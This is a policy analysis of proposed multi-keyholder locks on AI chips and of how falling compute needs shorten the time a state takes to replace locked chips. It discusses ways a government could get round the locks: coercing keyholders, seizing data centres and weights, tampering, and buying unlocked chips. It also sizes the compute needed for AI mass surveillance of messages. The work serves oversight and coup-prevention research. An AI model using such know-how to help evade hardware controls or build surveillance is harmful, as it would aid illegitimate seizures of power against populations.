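# How falling compute requirements shorten the time a state needs to replace locked AI chips

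## Background: locked AI chips and a state that builds its own

AI chips are processors specialised for the calculations behind modern artificial intelligence. Several research groups have proposed fitting them with a lock, so that a large installation works only while several independent parties approve. One purpose is to keep any single party, including the government of the country where the chips are located, from using AI to seize power illegitimately. That government could still buy or make unlocked chips, so the lock can only delay it. The length of the delay depends on how many unlocked chips the government needs, and that number falls as researchers find ways to get the same capability from less calculation.

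### What AI chips do

An AI chip performs very many simple arithmetic operations at the same time, mostly multiplications and additions. Engineers count these operations in FLOP (floating-point operations). Compute is the total amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. People often confuse the two, so it helps to check which one a figure refers to.

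To train a model, chips process an enormous amount of text, images or other data and gradually adjust the model's parameters (its weights) to improve its output. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question. The two make very different demands on hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how chips can be used to regulate AI, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It gives the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second and assumes that it reaches 30% of this in practice. At that rate, one H100 would need about 2,100 years to train GPT-4, and 10,000 would need about eleven weeks.

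The chips also have to work as one machine. Each handles a share of the job and must keep exchanging results with the others, so fast connections between chips matter almost as much as the chips themselves. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) put the leading developers' clusters at more than 100,000 H100s.

A finished model uses a tiny fraction of its training compute to produce one answer, and one copy typically runs on a single chip or a small group of chips. Separate copies need not communicate, so they can sit in different buildings. Even so, most AI compute already goes to inference, or running finished models, because so many people use them at once. Amazon's cloud business has estimated that inference takes up 90% of its own AI compute. A government needs few chips for one capable model to advise a small staff,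 but a great many for a model to read an entire population's messages.

### A lock with several keyholders

The proposal is modelled on the electronic locks on nuclear weapons (permissive action links), which require several authorised people to act before anyone can use the weapon. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes the equivalent for AI, chips that begin a large job only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, recommends sharing AI capabilities among several independent parties so that no small group gains exclusive access. Locking the chips is one way to maintain this sharing after a party changes its mind.

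Designers usually describe the rule as "k of n", meaning that any k of the n keyholders can authorise use. If five of seven must agree, a government that holds one key must win over or coerce four others, and any three keyholders can block use by refusing. Raising k makes a takeover harder but obstruction easier.

The most developed version of a locked AI chip is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) worked out for ARIA, a British research funding agency, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a smaller "guarantee processor", and all data entering or leaving the chip must pass through that processor. The guarantee processor can enforce rules, such as a limit on the compute used in a training run. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes its secret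 keys and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. The power to set the rules can lie with anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), describes how approvers vote on the rules. Every approver must sign a change, so each has a veto. Each set of rules expires, for example after three months, and the chips then stop working unless the owner installs a new set. A majority of approvers can extend the current rules, so a single holdout cannot shut down the system.

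The expiry date matters for any estimate of delay, because a government that breaks with the other keyholders keeps its locked chips running under the old rules until the current period ends. With three-month periods, it could have most of those three months to order unlocked chips while still using the locked ones. A second design, from Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), leaves much less time, since Petrie suggests licences that last for days. Each chip contains thousands of small security circuits, and each circuit controls an essential function, such as addition or data routing. The circuit generates a random number, and the authorising party returns a licence that is valid only for that number. The licence adds to an allowance, every operation reduces it, and the function stops when the allowance reaches zero.

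None of this work is mainly about domestic coups. The FlexHEG reports concern agreements between states that do not trust one another, and they acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling chips could itself be abused. A veto also gives its holder considerable power. For guarding against a coup, the choice of keyholders matters as much as the engineering, because five agencies that answer to the same president are in effect one keyholder.

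### How mature the locks are in 2026

Published evidence up to September 2025 shows that the components of a locked AI chip exist, but not a complete one. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the American security think tank CNAS, notes that iPhones already use hardware to block unauthorised software and that Google uses it to check that its data-centre chips are uncompromised. But manufacturers do not usually build such features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the device, and CNAS concludes that they "must be significantly hardened".

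In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) reported that they were working on a FlexHEG proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit. They did not intend it to meet all of their security requirements. In their 2025 overview, they expect a high standard of physical security and the accompanying software to take several years, and they allow that early versions may rely on ordinary locks, seals and cameras. A programme that began the month the overview appeared would be eighteen months old in October 2026. Petrie has also designed an off-switch circuit, 10,000 of which would occupy about 0.5% of an H100. He has analysed the design, but no one has attacked a chip that uses it. O'Gara and colleagues list cost, lead time and resistance to state-level tampering among the open problems.

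An analyst in 2026 should treat the multi-keyholder lock as a proposal unless newer announcements from chipmakers show otherwise. The delay would also depend on unlocked chips, because locks would arrive on new chips first and large stocks of recent unlocked ones would already be in use. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of these chips, with some recalled for refitting, but doubt that the count could ever be perfect, partly because governments may pressure companies to falsify their records.

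### Why a lock only buys time

A government that cannot get the approvals it needs has three ways around them. The first is to pressure the keyholders. How long this takes depends on who they are, and can't be worked out from engineering. The government can use its police against domestic companies and officials. Foreign governments, which Aarne and Petrie have in mind as approvers, are harder to pressure, though they may have their own reasons to approve.

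A state can also send soldiers to the data centre, but seizing the building would not give it the keys. In Petrie's design, the allowance resets to zero whenever a chip loses power, so a clumsy seizure could leave the state with no working chips. It would then have to defeat most of the security circuits on each of thousands of chips without damaging the logic beside them. Whether a determined state could do this is unknown. Petrie designs primarily against a secret project with about a billion dollars, and he lists a state that openly attacks chips in its possession as the more ambitious case to defend against. Aarne and Petrie doubt that the FlexHEG enclosure could, at first, count as perfectly tamper-proof against someone with unrestricted access. They would back it up with random inspections, which a government that had just seized the building would not allow.

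The remaining option is to replace the locked chips rather than tamper with them, and no improvement to the lock can prevent that. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to make chips could "gradually exit" by producing unlocked ones, and Aarne and Petrie add that this would at least give others a chance to react. They also note that no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, so a state acting alone would have to import, smuggle, or use older designs.

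The government will presumably take whichever way around the lock is quickest, so even a perfect lock with incorruptible keyholders can hold only until the government has replaced the chips. Analysts can estimate this replacement time, unlike the courage of a keyholder, because there is public evidence about chip output, chip speeds and the compute used for known models.

The time a state needs to replace locked AI chips is similar to breakout time in nuclear policy, the shortest time in which a state could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Inspectors try to keep breakout time long enough for others to respond. An important difference is that the compute required for a given AI capability falls over time, while the uranium required for a bomb stays about the same.

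### Algorithmic efficiency and rebuild time

Models trained with more compute generally do better, so a graph with compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis shows a rising curve. Capability here could be the score on a fixed test. The compute a government needs is the amount at which the curve reaches the score it wants. When researchers find a better algorithm, better data or a better way of training, the whole curve shifts to the left, and the same score takes less compute.

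Algorithmic efficiency is the capability obtained per unit of compute, and the leftward shift is what a rise in it looks like. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is the standard example: its inventors used about as much data and compute as their predecessors and got more out of them. The size of the shift can be written as an annual efficiency factor, f, the number by which the compute needed for a fixed capability is divided each year. If f is 3, a capability that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today takes 3 × 10^24 in a year and 10^24 in two. (The 3 is for illustration, as measured rates vary.)

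Cheaper hardware is a separate trend. Chips improve, so a dollar buys more operations each year, but the model still takes the same number of FLOP and the curve on the graph does not move. CNAS combines the two trends when it observes that the hardware needed for a given dangerous capability keeps shrinking. That is reasonable when discussing export controls, but the two trends affect a state that has to rebuild differently. O'Gara and colleagues stress that algorithms can be copied around the world, while chips are physical objects that a supplier can withhold. A government under embargo may get the new training method from a published paper and still be unable to buy the new chip. Falling prices for training a model usually reflect both trends, so a price series is not a good measure of f.

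Aarne and Petrie answer the worry about algorithmic efficiency by pointing out that the same advances help those with more compute, who stay ahead and can use their lead to build defences. Controlling the frontier as it moves would then be enough. This reply is reasonable where the danger comes from having the most advanced AI, but weaker where a government needs only a fixed level of capability to control its own population, since more advanced AI elsewhere may do little for those people.

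Rebuild time is the time a state needs to assemble enough unlocked chips for its purpose if the compute required stays at today's level. Effective rebuild time accounts for the requirement falling while the state builds. In a hypothetical example, a state that needs 10,000 chips and can add 500 a month has a rebuild time of 20 months. If better methods cut the need to 5,000 chips by the tenth month, its effective rebuild time is 10 months.

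### The questions an estimate has to answer

1. Which capability does the state want, and what does it already hold? The range is wide. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took under 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly a hundredth of the compute behind GPT-4. A state that already has the weights of a suitable model can skip the training and needs chips only to run it.
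2. How much compute does that capability take today, for training, for inference or for both?
3. How fast does the requirement fall?
4. Does the state actually get the gains? Some methods appear in print within weeks, and others stay inside the company that found them.
5. What do the state's chips deliver on a real task? The H100 calculation above assumed 30% of peak speed, and older or badly connected chips may manage less.
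6. How long does it all take, counting the wait before the first chips run at all? Better algorithms do nothing to shorten the time it takes to find a site and connect it to the power grid.

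## Deciding which capability the state is after and what it already holds

An estimate of rebuild time starts with the number of chips the state needs. That number depends mostly on what the state wants to use AI for and what it already holds. Some uses need a fixed level of capability, while others need a model about as good as a rival's. The state may have no model, a finished frontier model, or something in between. Depending on these two factors, the requirement can range from a handful of chips to a hundred thousand.

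### A set level or a moving target

A government that wants software to transcribe phone calls, recognise faces in camera footage and pick out people who are organising against it needs a fixed level of capability. Software that is good enough for these jobs this year will probably be good enough next year, whatever laboratories abroad release, so the danger doesn't depend on keeping up with them. Breaking into another power's computer networks is harder because the defenders have AI too and keep improving it. The danger there is relative, since the attacker needs something close to parity with the best models in the world.

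Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of why falling requirements help these two governments so differently. They plot performance against training spending rather than compute, so both cheaper chips and better algorithms shift the curve. The horizontal shift is the access effect, in which more people can reach a given performance because it takes less money. The vertical shift is the performance effect, in which a given sum buys better performance.

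In one example, a large AI developer, a mid-sized company and an individual each spend a constant amount on training. At first, nobody can train a model that performs well enough to have "capability X". The large developer reaches it after one round of efficiency gains, and the company after another. Eventually the individual can afford it too, but by then the large developer is far beyond X. Something similar happened in image recognition, where the cost of training a model to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

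For a fixed danger, only the access effect matters, and better algorithms divide the compute the state needs by f every year. For a relative danger, the algorithmic gains cancel out if the state and its rival have equally good algorithms. Equal performance then takes equal compute, so the state has to match whatever its rival uses. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose that growth continues, f is 3, and a frontier model takes 100 units of compute to train today. In a year, training an equally capable model will take about 33 units, while matching the new frontier will take 500.

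Many cases fall between these two. A state might manage with models a year behind its rival's. The frontier model of a year ago took 20 units to train, and today's algorithms would match it with about 7, so accepting a one-year lag cuts the training compute to about a fifteenth of what parity requires. An analyst who uses "parity" in an estimate should therefore say how much lag the state could accept.

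### Does it help that leaders stay ahead?

Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually find new dangerous capabilities first and can keep their lead while older capabilities spread. Governments can therefore deal with the worst risks, at least for a time, by overseeing a few large developers. The leaders can also use their better models for defence, for example to find and fix software flaws before others exploit them with weaker models. AI companies raised their investment thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the top end, and leading developers have become reluctant to publish their methods. Both trends strengthen the argument, though the simple model leaves them out.

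Tests in 2026 support the premise that leaders stay ahead. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. It judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Pilz and colleagues describe performance ceilings, where further improvement stops being useful. At such a ceiling, the leader gains almost nothing from more compute and everyone else catches up, so the lead may not protect anyone. Much of what a surveillance state wants is near a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and face recognition has reached error rates as low as one in a thousand on a test set of visa photographs. A weak language model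 in a content filter may already catch most of its target phrases.

Pilz and colleagues add that once performance reaches a ceiling, leaders could still defend themselves by running more or faster copies of their models. This is plausible in cybersecurity, where a defender can patch the vulnerability, but much less so for a camera network, because someone else's better face recogniser does not hide anybody's face from the cameras. They concede that in biology, too, even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

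A domestic crackdown adds a difficulty that their model leaves out. Companies and foreign governments would have the best AI models. Someone would have to get those models to the citizens, judges and journalists in danger inside the country, and their government could block the connection.

The lead does matter in a contest between powers. Pilz and colleagues call this zero-sum competition, citing share trading and lawsuits, where a small edge can decide the outcome. A state that rebuilds slowly while its rival keeps growing may never catch up, so a lock could remain useful for a long time.

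For domestic control, an analyst should start from a fixed level of capability, then ask whether the population could raise the level the state needs. People under surveillance do adapt, with encryption or coded language. Defining the level by an existing model, such as "as good as GPT-5.2", helps because a named model has a release date and sometimes an estimate of its compute. There is some evidence that models behind the frontier can do work harder than sorting messages, such as writing code for paying customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that took Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion. In agentic tasks, a model carries out many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser.

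### Three starting positions

**Training from scratch.** A state with no suitable model needs the most chips by far. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a paper on whether governments could still halt AI development, that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and can then run on "only a few". Less ambitious models take less computation to train. Epoch AI estimates about 6 × 10^24 FLOP for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2. At the 30% of peak speed assumed earlier for the H100, 10,000 of those chips would train Kimi K2.5 in a little over three weeks, not counting failed runs and experiments. Few states would need to train from scratch while others give comparable models away. A state might still choose to if it feared hidden flaws in a foreign model or wanted something that nobody had published.

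**Adapting an open-weight model.** Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 TB, which fits on one ordinary disk. The state can download them long before any crisis, and nobody can take them back. It can then continue the training on its own material, which is called post-training. GLM-5.3 shows how far this can go. Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to post-training, writing in its August 2026 announcement that "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). A state might need less than that, perhaps only fluency in a local language and a willingness to follow orders. The willingness may need little work, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards already allow help with developing software attacks.

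Post-training still uses compute. In reinforcement learning, a common method, the model attempts a task very many times and is trained to repeat what worked. Generating the attempts is inference, so a state that adapts a model this way uses part of its compute for the same kind of work as running the model.

**Holding a seized frontier model.** A government that raids a data centre may get the weights of the best model in the country, even if the chips there stop working. Barnett explains that the weights are hard to protect because developers train a model as many copies across many chips and save more copies along the way, and nobody has found a way to verify that all of them are gone. He adds that a developer could extract weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could. A government can coerce the developer's staff, and would need some of them anyway to get the model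 running on unfamiliar chips.

A seized model is up to date on the day of the raid, but it becomes outdated as newer models appear. This hardly matters if the danger comes from reaching a fixed level of capability, but if it depends on keeping up with rivals, the state falls behind as soon as they release a better model and again needs chips for training.

A state that already has an open-weight or seized model needs compute mostly for inference. Barnett argues that an international halt to AI development could prevent the training of a dangerous model much more easily than it could contain one afterwards, because containment would require monitoring even small clusters. Locks face the same problem, because a state that needs only a few chips to run one copy will find them. Against a state that already has a model, locks can therefore delay only large-scale deployment.

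### How far open-weight models trail

The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Several organisations measure it with different tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests) in its Epoch Capabilities Index and publishes narrower comparisons in *Data Insights* and *Open-weight models*. CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own evaluations.

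| Who measured | What they compared | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General capability, GLM-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| AISI | Cyber capability, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber capability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | about 7 months |

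It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. It has narrowed on cyber tasks, where AISI measured 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models, but on the general index Epoch AI's estimate has risen from three months to four. *How far behind are open models?* compares public with private tests, and its results suggest that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to a well-known test more easily than to one they have never seen. The comparison may overstate the gap, though, because people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, some of which serve open models badly.

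For planning, half a year is a fair central figure for how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and a year is a cautious figure. The lag matters only if the state wants a capability that closed models have and open-weight models don't. The state can then wait for an open-weight model with that capability instead of training its own, so training can add no more time to the replacement estimate than the lag. This limit holds only while companies keep publishing their weights. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models on Epoch AI's list, and they or their government could stop the releases.

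### Chips for one running copy

A model can run at a useful speed only if its weights fit into the fast memory attached to the chips, so memory sets the minimum number of chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, a common compressed format, the weights take up 500 GB. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has 13.4 TB of fast memory, or about 186 GB per chip. Three chips can hold the weights, and a fourth leaves room for the text the model is working on.

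Larger models need proportionally more memory. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Tunguz (2026), so it takes up 1.4 TB in the same format and needs eight chips. The sizes of closed models are secret. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, guesses that the largest at the end of 2025 had several trillion parameters, and Epoch AI infers from prices that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6. A seized model with five trillion parameters would need about 14 chips. Even if that guess is wrong by a factor of five, any government and many companies could get enough chips to run one copy.

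### Chips for a million

Multiplying four chips by a million gives far too high an answer, because one set of weights in memory can serve many conversations at once. To write one token (a word or piece of a word) for one user, a rack has to read the weights from memory, which takes about 0.87 milliseconds for Kimi K2.6, but the same read can serve hundreds of other users. Epoch AI calculates that a rack's total output keeps rising until about 870 users share each read, after which the calculations take longer than the memory reads. A few officials with a private copy would leave most of their chips' capacity idle.

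So for large numbers of instances, the useful quantity is tokens per second. Epoch AI calculated that an ideal GB200 rack could write about 640,000 a second if the model reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. It then fitted the calculation to 111 real runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5, which lowered the figure to 400,000. Epoch AI treats 35 tokens a second, or roughly 25 English words, as the slowest speed that users find acceptable. A million instances writing at that speed produce 35 million tokens a second, which requires 88 racks, or about 6,300 chips.

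The number of chips needed to run a million instances of a model depends heavily on the length of the inputs. Epoch AI estimated the combined output, for short and long inputs, of all the GB200 chips and their successors, GB300 chips, sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million chips in total. Dividing that output by the number of chips gives the output per chip, from which we can calculate the number needed for a million instances.

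| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output of all 3.4 million chips, tokens per second | Output per chip | Chips for a million instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 5,800 | 6,000 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 1,700 | 20,000 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 145 | 240,000 |

The last row is probably too high for an agent that works on one file all day. Epoch AI assumes the model rereads all 128,000 tokens before every answer, but a well-built system would keep much of that work in memory. Other errors make the estimates too low. The experiments behind the fit used systems much smaller than a full rack, and they fell short of the ideal calculation by a factor of five on average, though by less at high volumes. A ministry that has never run a large cluster will do worse than the companies in Epoch AI's data.

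Not every purpose needs a million instances, so it is better to estimate the number of chips from the job the state wants done. For example, a state might want a model to screen every message in a country of 50 million people who each send 40 a day, or 2 billion in all. For each message, the model reads 1,000 tokens, including instructions and some of the earlier conversation, and writes a verdict of 125 tokens. That makes 250 billion output tokens a day, or 2.9 million a second. At 5,800 tokens a second per chip, about 500 chips could do it. These inputs are invented, but an analyst can replace them one at a time. Five hundred chips is far fewer than the 10,000 or more that Barnett allows for training a frontier model, and the state could need fewer still if a small model discarded the harmless messages first.

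### How fast inference gets cheaper

A given job needs fewer chips as models improve, and the fullest evidence on how fast that number falls comes from prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running each model on three tests: graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs. They used archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and records of how many tokens each model used. They then estimated how much the cost of a given score fell per year, including only models that offered a better score or a lower price than any earlier model.

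The price of reaching a fixed score fell about fivefold a year in science and almost twelvefold in mathematics. The estimate for software is about 4.7-fold a year, but it rests on so little data that the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, which means the price may not have fallen.

Prices also reflect profit margins and better hardware. To remove the margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition keeps the price close to the cost of the chips. They then divided by the yearly improvement in hardware, which lowers the cost of the same performance by about 30%. This left a yearly factor of about 3.2 for science (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) and 3.3 for mathematics (1.4 to 7.9). They treat this as algorithmic progress in a broad sense that includes better training data and distillation, in which a small model learns from the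 outputs of a stronger one.

A factor of 3 a year is a better starting point for counting chips than the much larger figures for falling prices. Epoch AI reports that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes the difference to hardware, pricing and the use of extra compute in training to get a model that is cheaper to run.

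The factor of about 3 applies only to the best buys. Across all the open-weight models in the data, the hardware-adjusted cost of a given science score did not fall (a factor of 0.85, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.7), so a surveillance state gets the gain only if it keeps switching to the most efficient model. The fall is also much steeper for high scores than for low ones. Before any adjustment for hardware, the price of the highest band of science scores fell 31-fold a year, and that of the lowest band only 1.7-fold. The price of a capability falls quickly when it is new but has less room to fall once it has been ordinary for years, as may be the case for much of what a police ministry wants.

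Measurements of energy use show a similar trend for simple tasks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes a study in which models small enough to run on a personal computer answered 88.7% of one-off questions accurately in 2025, up from about 23% in 2023. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold over the two years. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 3.1-fold of this gain, or about 1.8-fold a year, to factors other than hardware. A state may not need data-centre chips for questions of this difficulty.

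Chips are also getting better at running models faster than their FLOP counts are rising. In November 2026, Epoch AI's Data Insights reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore supported almost 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year before. The most likely reason is memory. Agents repeatedly reread long texts, so they depend on how quickly data moves in and out of memory, and Epoch AI's estimates from May show the world's total memory bandwidth growing faster than its total compute. A state under embargo gets none of this gain until it can obtain the new chips. If it is trying to match a rival's workforce of AI agents, its target also rises, because a rival that keeps pace with the world total has 4.6 times as much capacity after a year.

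### Reasoning models pull the other way

Since late 2024, developers have improved their models partly by having them reason for longer. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens of intermediate steps before it answers, and each token takes compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a test rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, while the price of reaching any fixed score fell. In their hypothetical example, inference gets ten times cheaper but one more percentage point on the test takes a hundred times as much of it, so the record costs ten times more than before. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2024.

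The share of progress that depends on this extra spending varies by subject. On the science questions, about half of the improvement over time disappears when Gundlach and colleagues hold cost constant. In mathematics and software, the record scores rose only 14% and 12% faster, respectively, than the cost-adjusted ones. They suspect that reinforcement learning during training accounted for more of the progress in those two subjects, since it can improve a model without making it more expensive to run.

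A state with a fixed purpose needs only a model that does the job, and the compute this takes keeps falling. It can mostly ignore the rising compute needed for record performance. A state competing with rivals needs longer reasoning, so its need for chips can grow even as each token takes less compute to produce.

Longer reasoning also gives a state some choice about how to divide its compute between training and inference. Barnett notes that running a model for longer can raise its capability, possibly to dangerous levels, although this might take so much compute that only large clusters could manage it. Developers already make the opposite trade, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites estimates that using ten to a hundred times more compute in training can cut inference compute by about a factor of ten. If the trade is reversible at similar rates, a state with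 too few chips to train a strong model could train a weaker one with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute and use about ten times as much compute for each answer. This suits a government with a few hard questions, such as how to plan a raid, but is impractical for one that wants to read 2 billion messages a day.

If officials in the messages example asked for 2,500 tokens of reasoning on every message instead of 125-token verdicts, output would rise twentyfold and the requirement would go from 500 chips to roughly 10,000. With efficiency improving threefold a year, the requirement would fall to about 3,300 chips after one year and 1,100 after two, provided officials did not ask for still longer reasoning.

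## Counting the compute the capability takes today

A state that can download a suitable model needs chips mostly to run it. If it has to train one, the analyst must calculate how much compute training takes with today's methods. Developers of closed models keep these figures secret, but DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its model weights, has published enough to allow a fairly exact count. It also published a cost of about six million dollars, which many readers mistook for the price of building a frontier model from scratch.

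### A rule of thumb for training compute

The usual formula for language models is:

Training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to the methods behind its database of AI models, gives the derivation. Passing one token forward through the network takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. In training, a backward pass then works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much calculation, or another 4 FLOP. If the developer goes through the data more than once, the tokens count each time.

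The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their parameters into groups called experts and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. In most of its layers, one expert processes every token, and the model picks eight more from a pool of 256. Each token therefore uses only about 37 billion parameters in the forward and backward passes. An analyst who puts 671 billion into the formula gets an answer about 18 times the correct one. The chips still need enough memory to hold all 671 billion.

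The formula omits some of the calculation because it has no term for text length. Attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, takes more calculation per token as the text gets longer. Epoch AI still uses the formula for V3. The formula is probably less accurate for DeepSeek's newer V4 models, giving too low a figure, because they trained on passages of up to a million tokens, although DeepSeek also found ways to compress the attention step.

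### The count for DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives both inputs. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, covered 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 37 billion and 14.8 trillion gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek did not publish a FLOP figure, but Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* contains the same calculation, rounded to 3 × 10^24.

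An analyst can check the result against the hardware. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips, which much of V3's design works around. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on the whole cluster, so pre-training lasted about 54 days. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 can process at a peak of about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At that speed the chips could have done 1.45 × 10^25 FLOP in 54 days, so the result implies they ran at about 23% of peak.

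An analyst who knew only the chip-hours and used the earlier H100 assumptions, 30% of 990 trillion FLOP per second, would have estimated 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is close, but partly by luck, because the assumed speed is too low for 8-bit numbers, the assumed 30% is too high, and the two errors nearly cancel. Epoch AI and the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose AI models, both count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. An H800 does 8-bit operations about one and a half times as fast as 16-bit ones, so training in 8-bit can take fewer chips than the FLOP count suggests.

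### Adding the reinforcement learning for R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it made from V3 by reinforcement learning. It published the cost later that year in an updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Using 512 H800s, DeepSeek spent about 198 hours training a trial model called R1-Zero, then about 80 hours training R1 itself. The table lists these figures alongside V3's. DeepSeek calculated every cost at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

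| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Generating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total (arithmetic) | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Reinforcement learning added only 5% to the chip-hours, but it raised the score on a 2024 mathematics competition for high-school students from 39% for V3 to 80% for R1. An analyst who judges a model's capability from its pre-training compute alone would miss this gain. However, R1, like other reasoning models, takes more compute to run.

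Outsiders find post-training compute much harder to estimate than pre-training compute. Before DeepSeek published its costs, Epoch AI estimated that the first phase of post-training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and a million dollars. It had to guess how many answers the model generated at each step, which it called its biggest uncertainty. The actual cost was about a fifth of the estimate.

Press reports added some confusion. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* gives the training time as 80 hours, but that covers only the second phase. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* states more clearly that the $294,000 is in addition to roughly $6 million for the base model.

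### The count for DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released two successors to V3 in April 2026, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the formula, pre-training Flash took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter less than V3 took sixteen months earlier. Pre-training Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times as much as V3.

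DeepSeek compared the base models (the models as they stood after pre-training) on 24 standard tests, using its own testing system and the same settings throughout. The older model in the comparison was V3.2, which still had V3's design, as The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* explains. Flash beat V3.2 on 17 tests, lost on six and tied on one, counting a gap of 0.3 points or less as a tie, as DeepSeek does. It did best on general knowledge tests. Its clearest losses were on a programming test, where it trailed by 7 points, and on a set of mathematics problems, where it trailed by 3. So Flash can replace V3.2 for many purposes, but a state that wanted a base model for writing software would have reason to hesitate.

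The drop from 3.3 to 2.5 is only a 1.3-fold saving in sixteen months, far less than the threefold a year in the earlier illustrations. But the comparison understates the progress. Flash did better than the older model on most tests, so matching the older model would have taken even less compute. V3.2 also had more training than V3, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 4 × 10^24. DeepSeek also gave Flash few active parameters and trained it on many tokens, which reduces the compute needed to run a model but uses more training compute than necessary to reach a given score.

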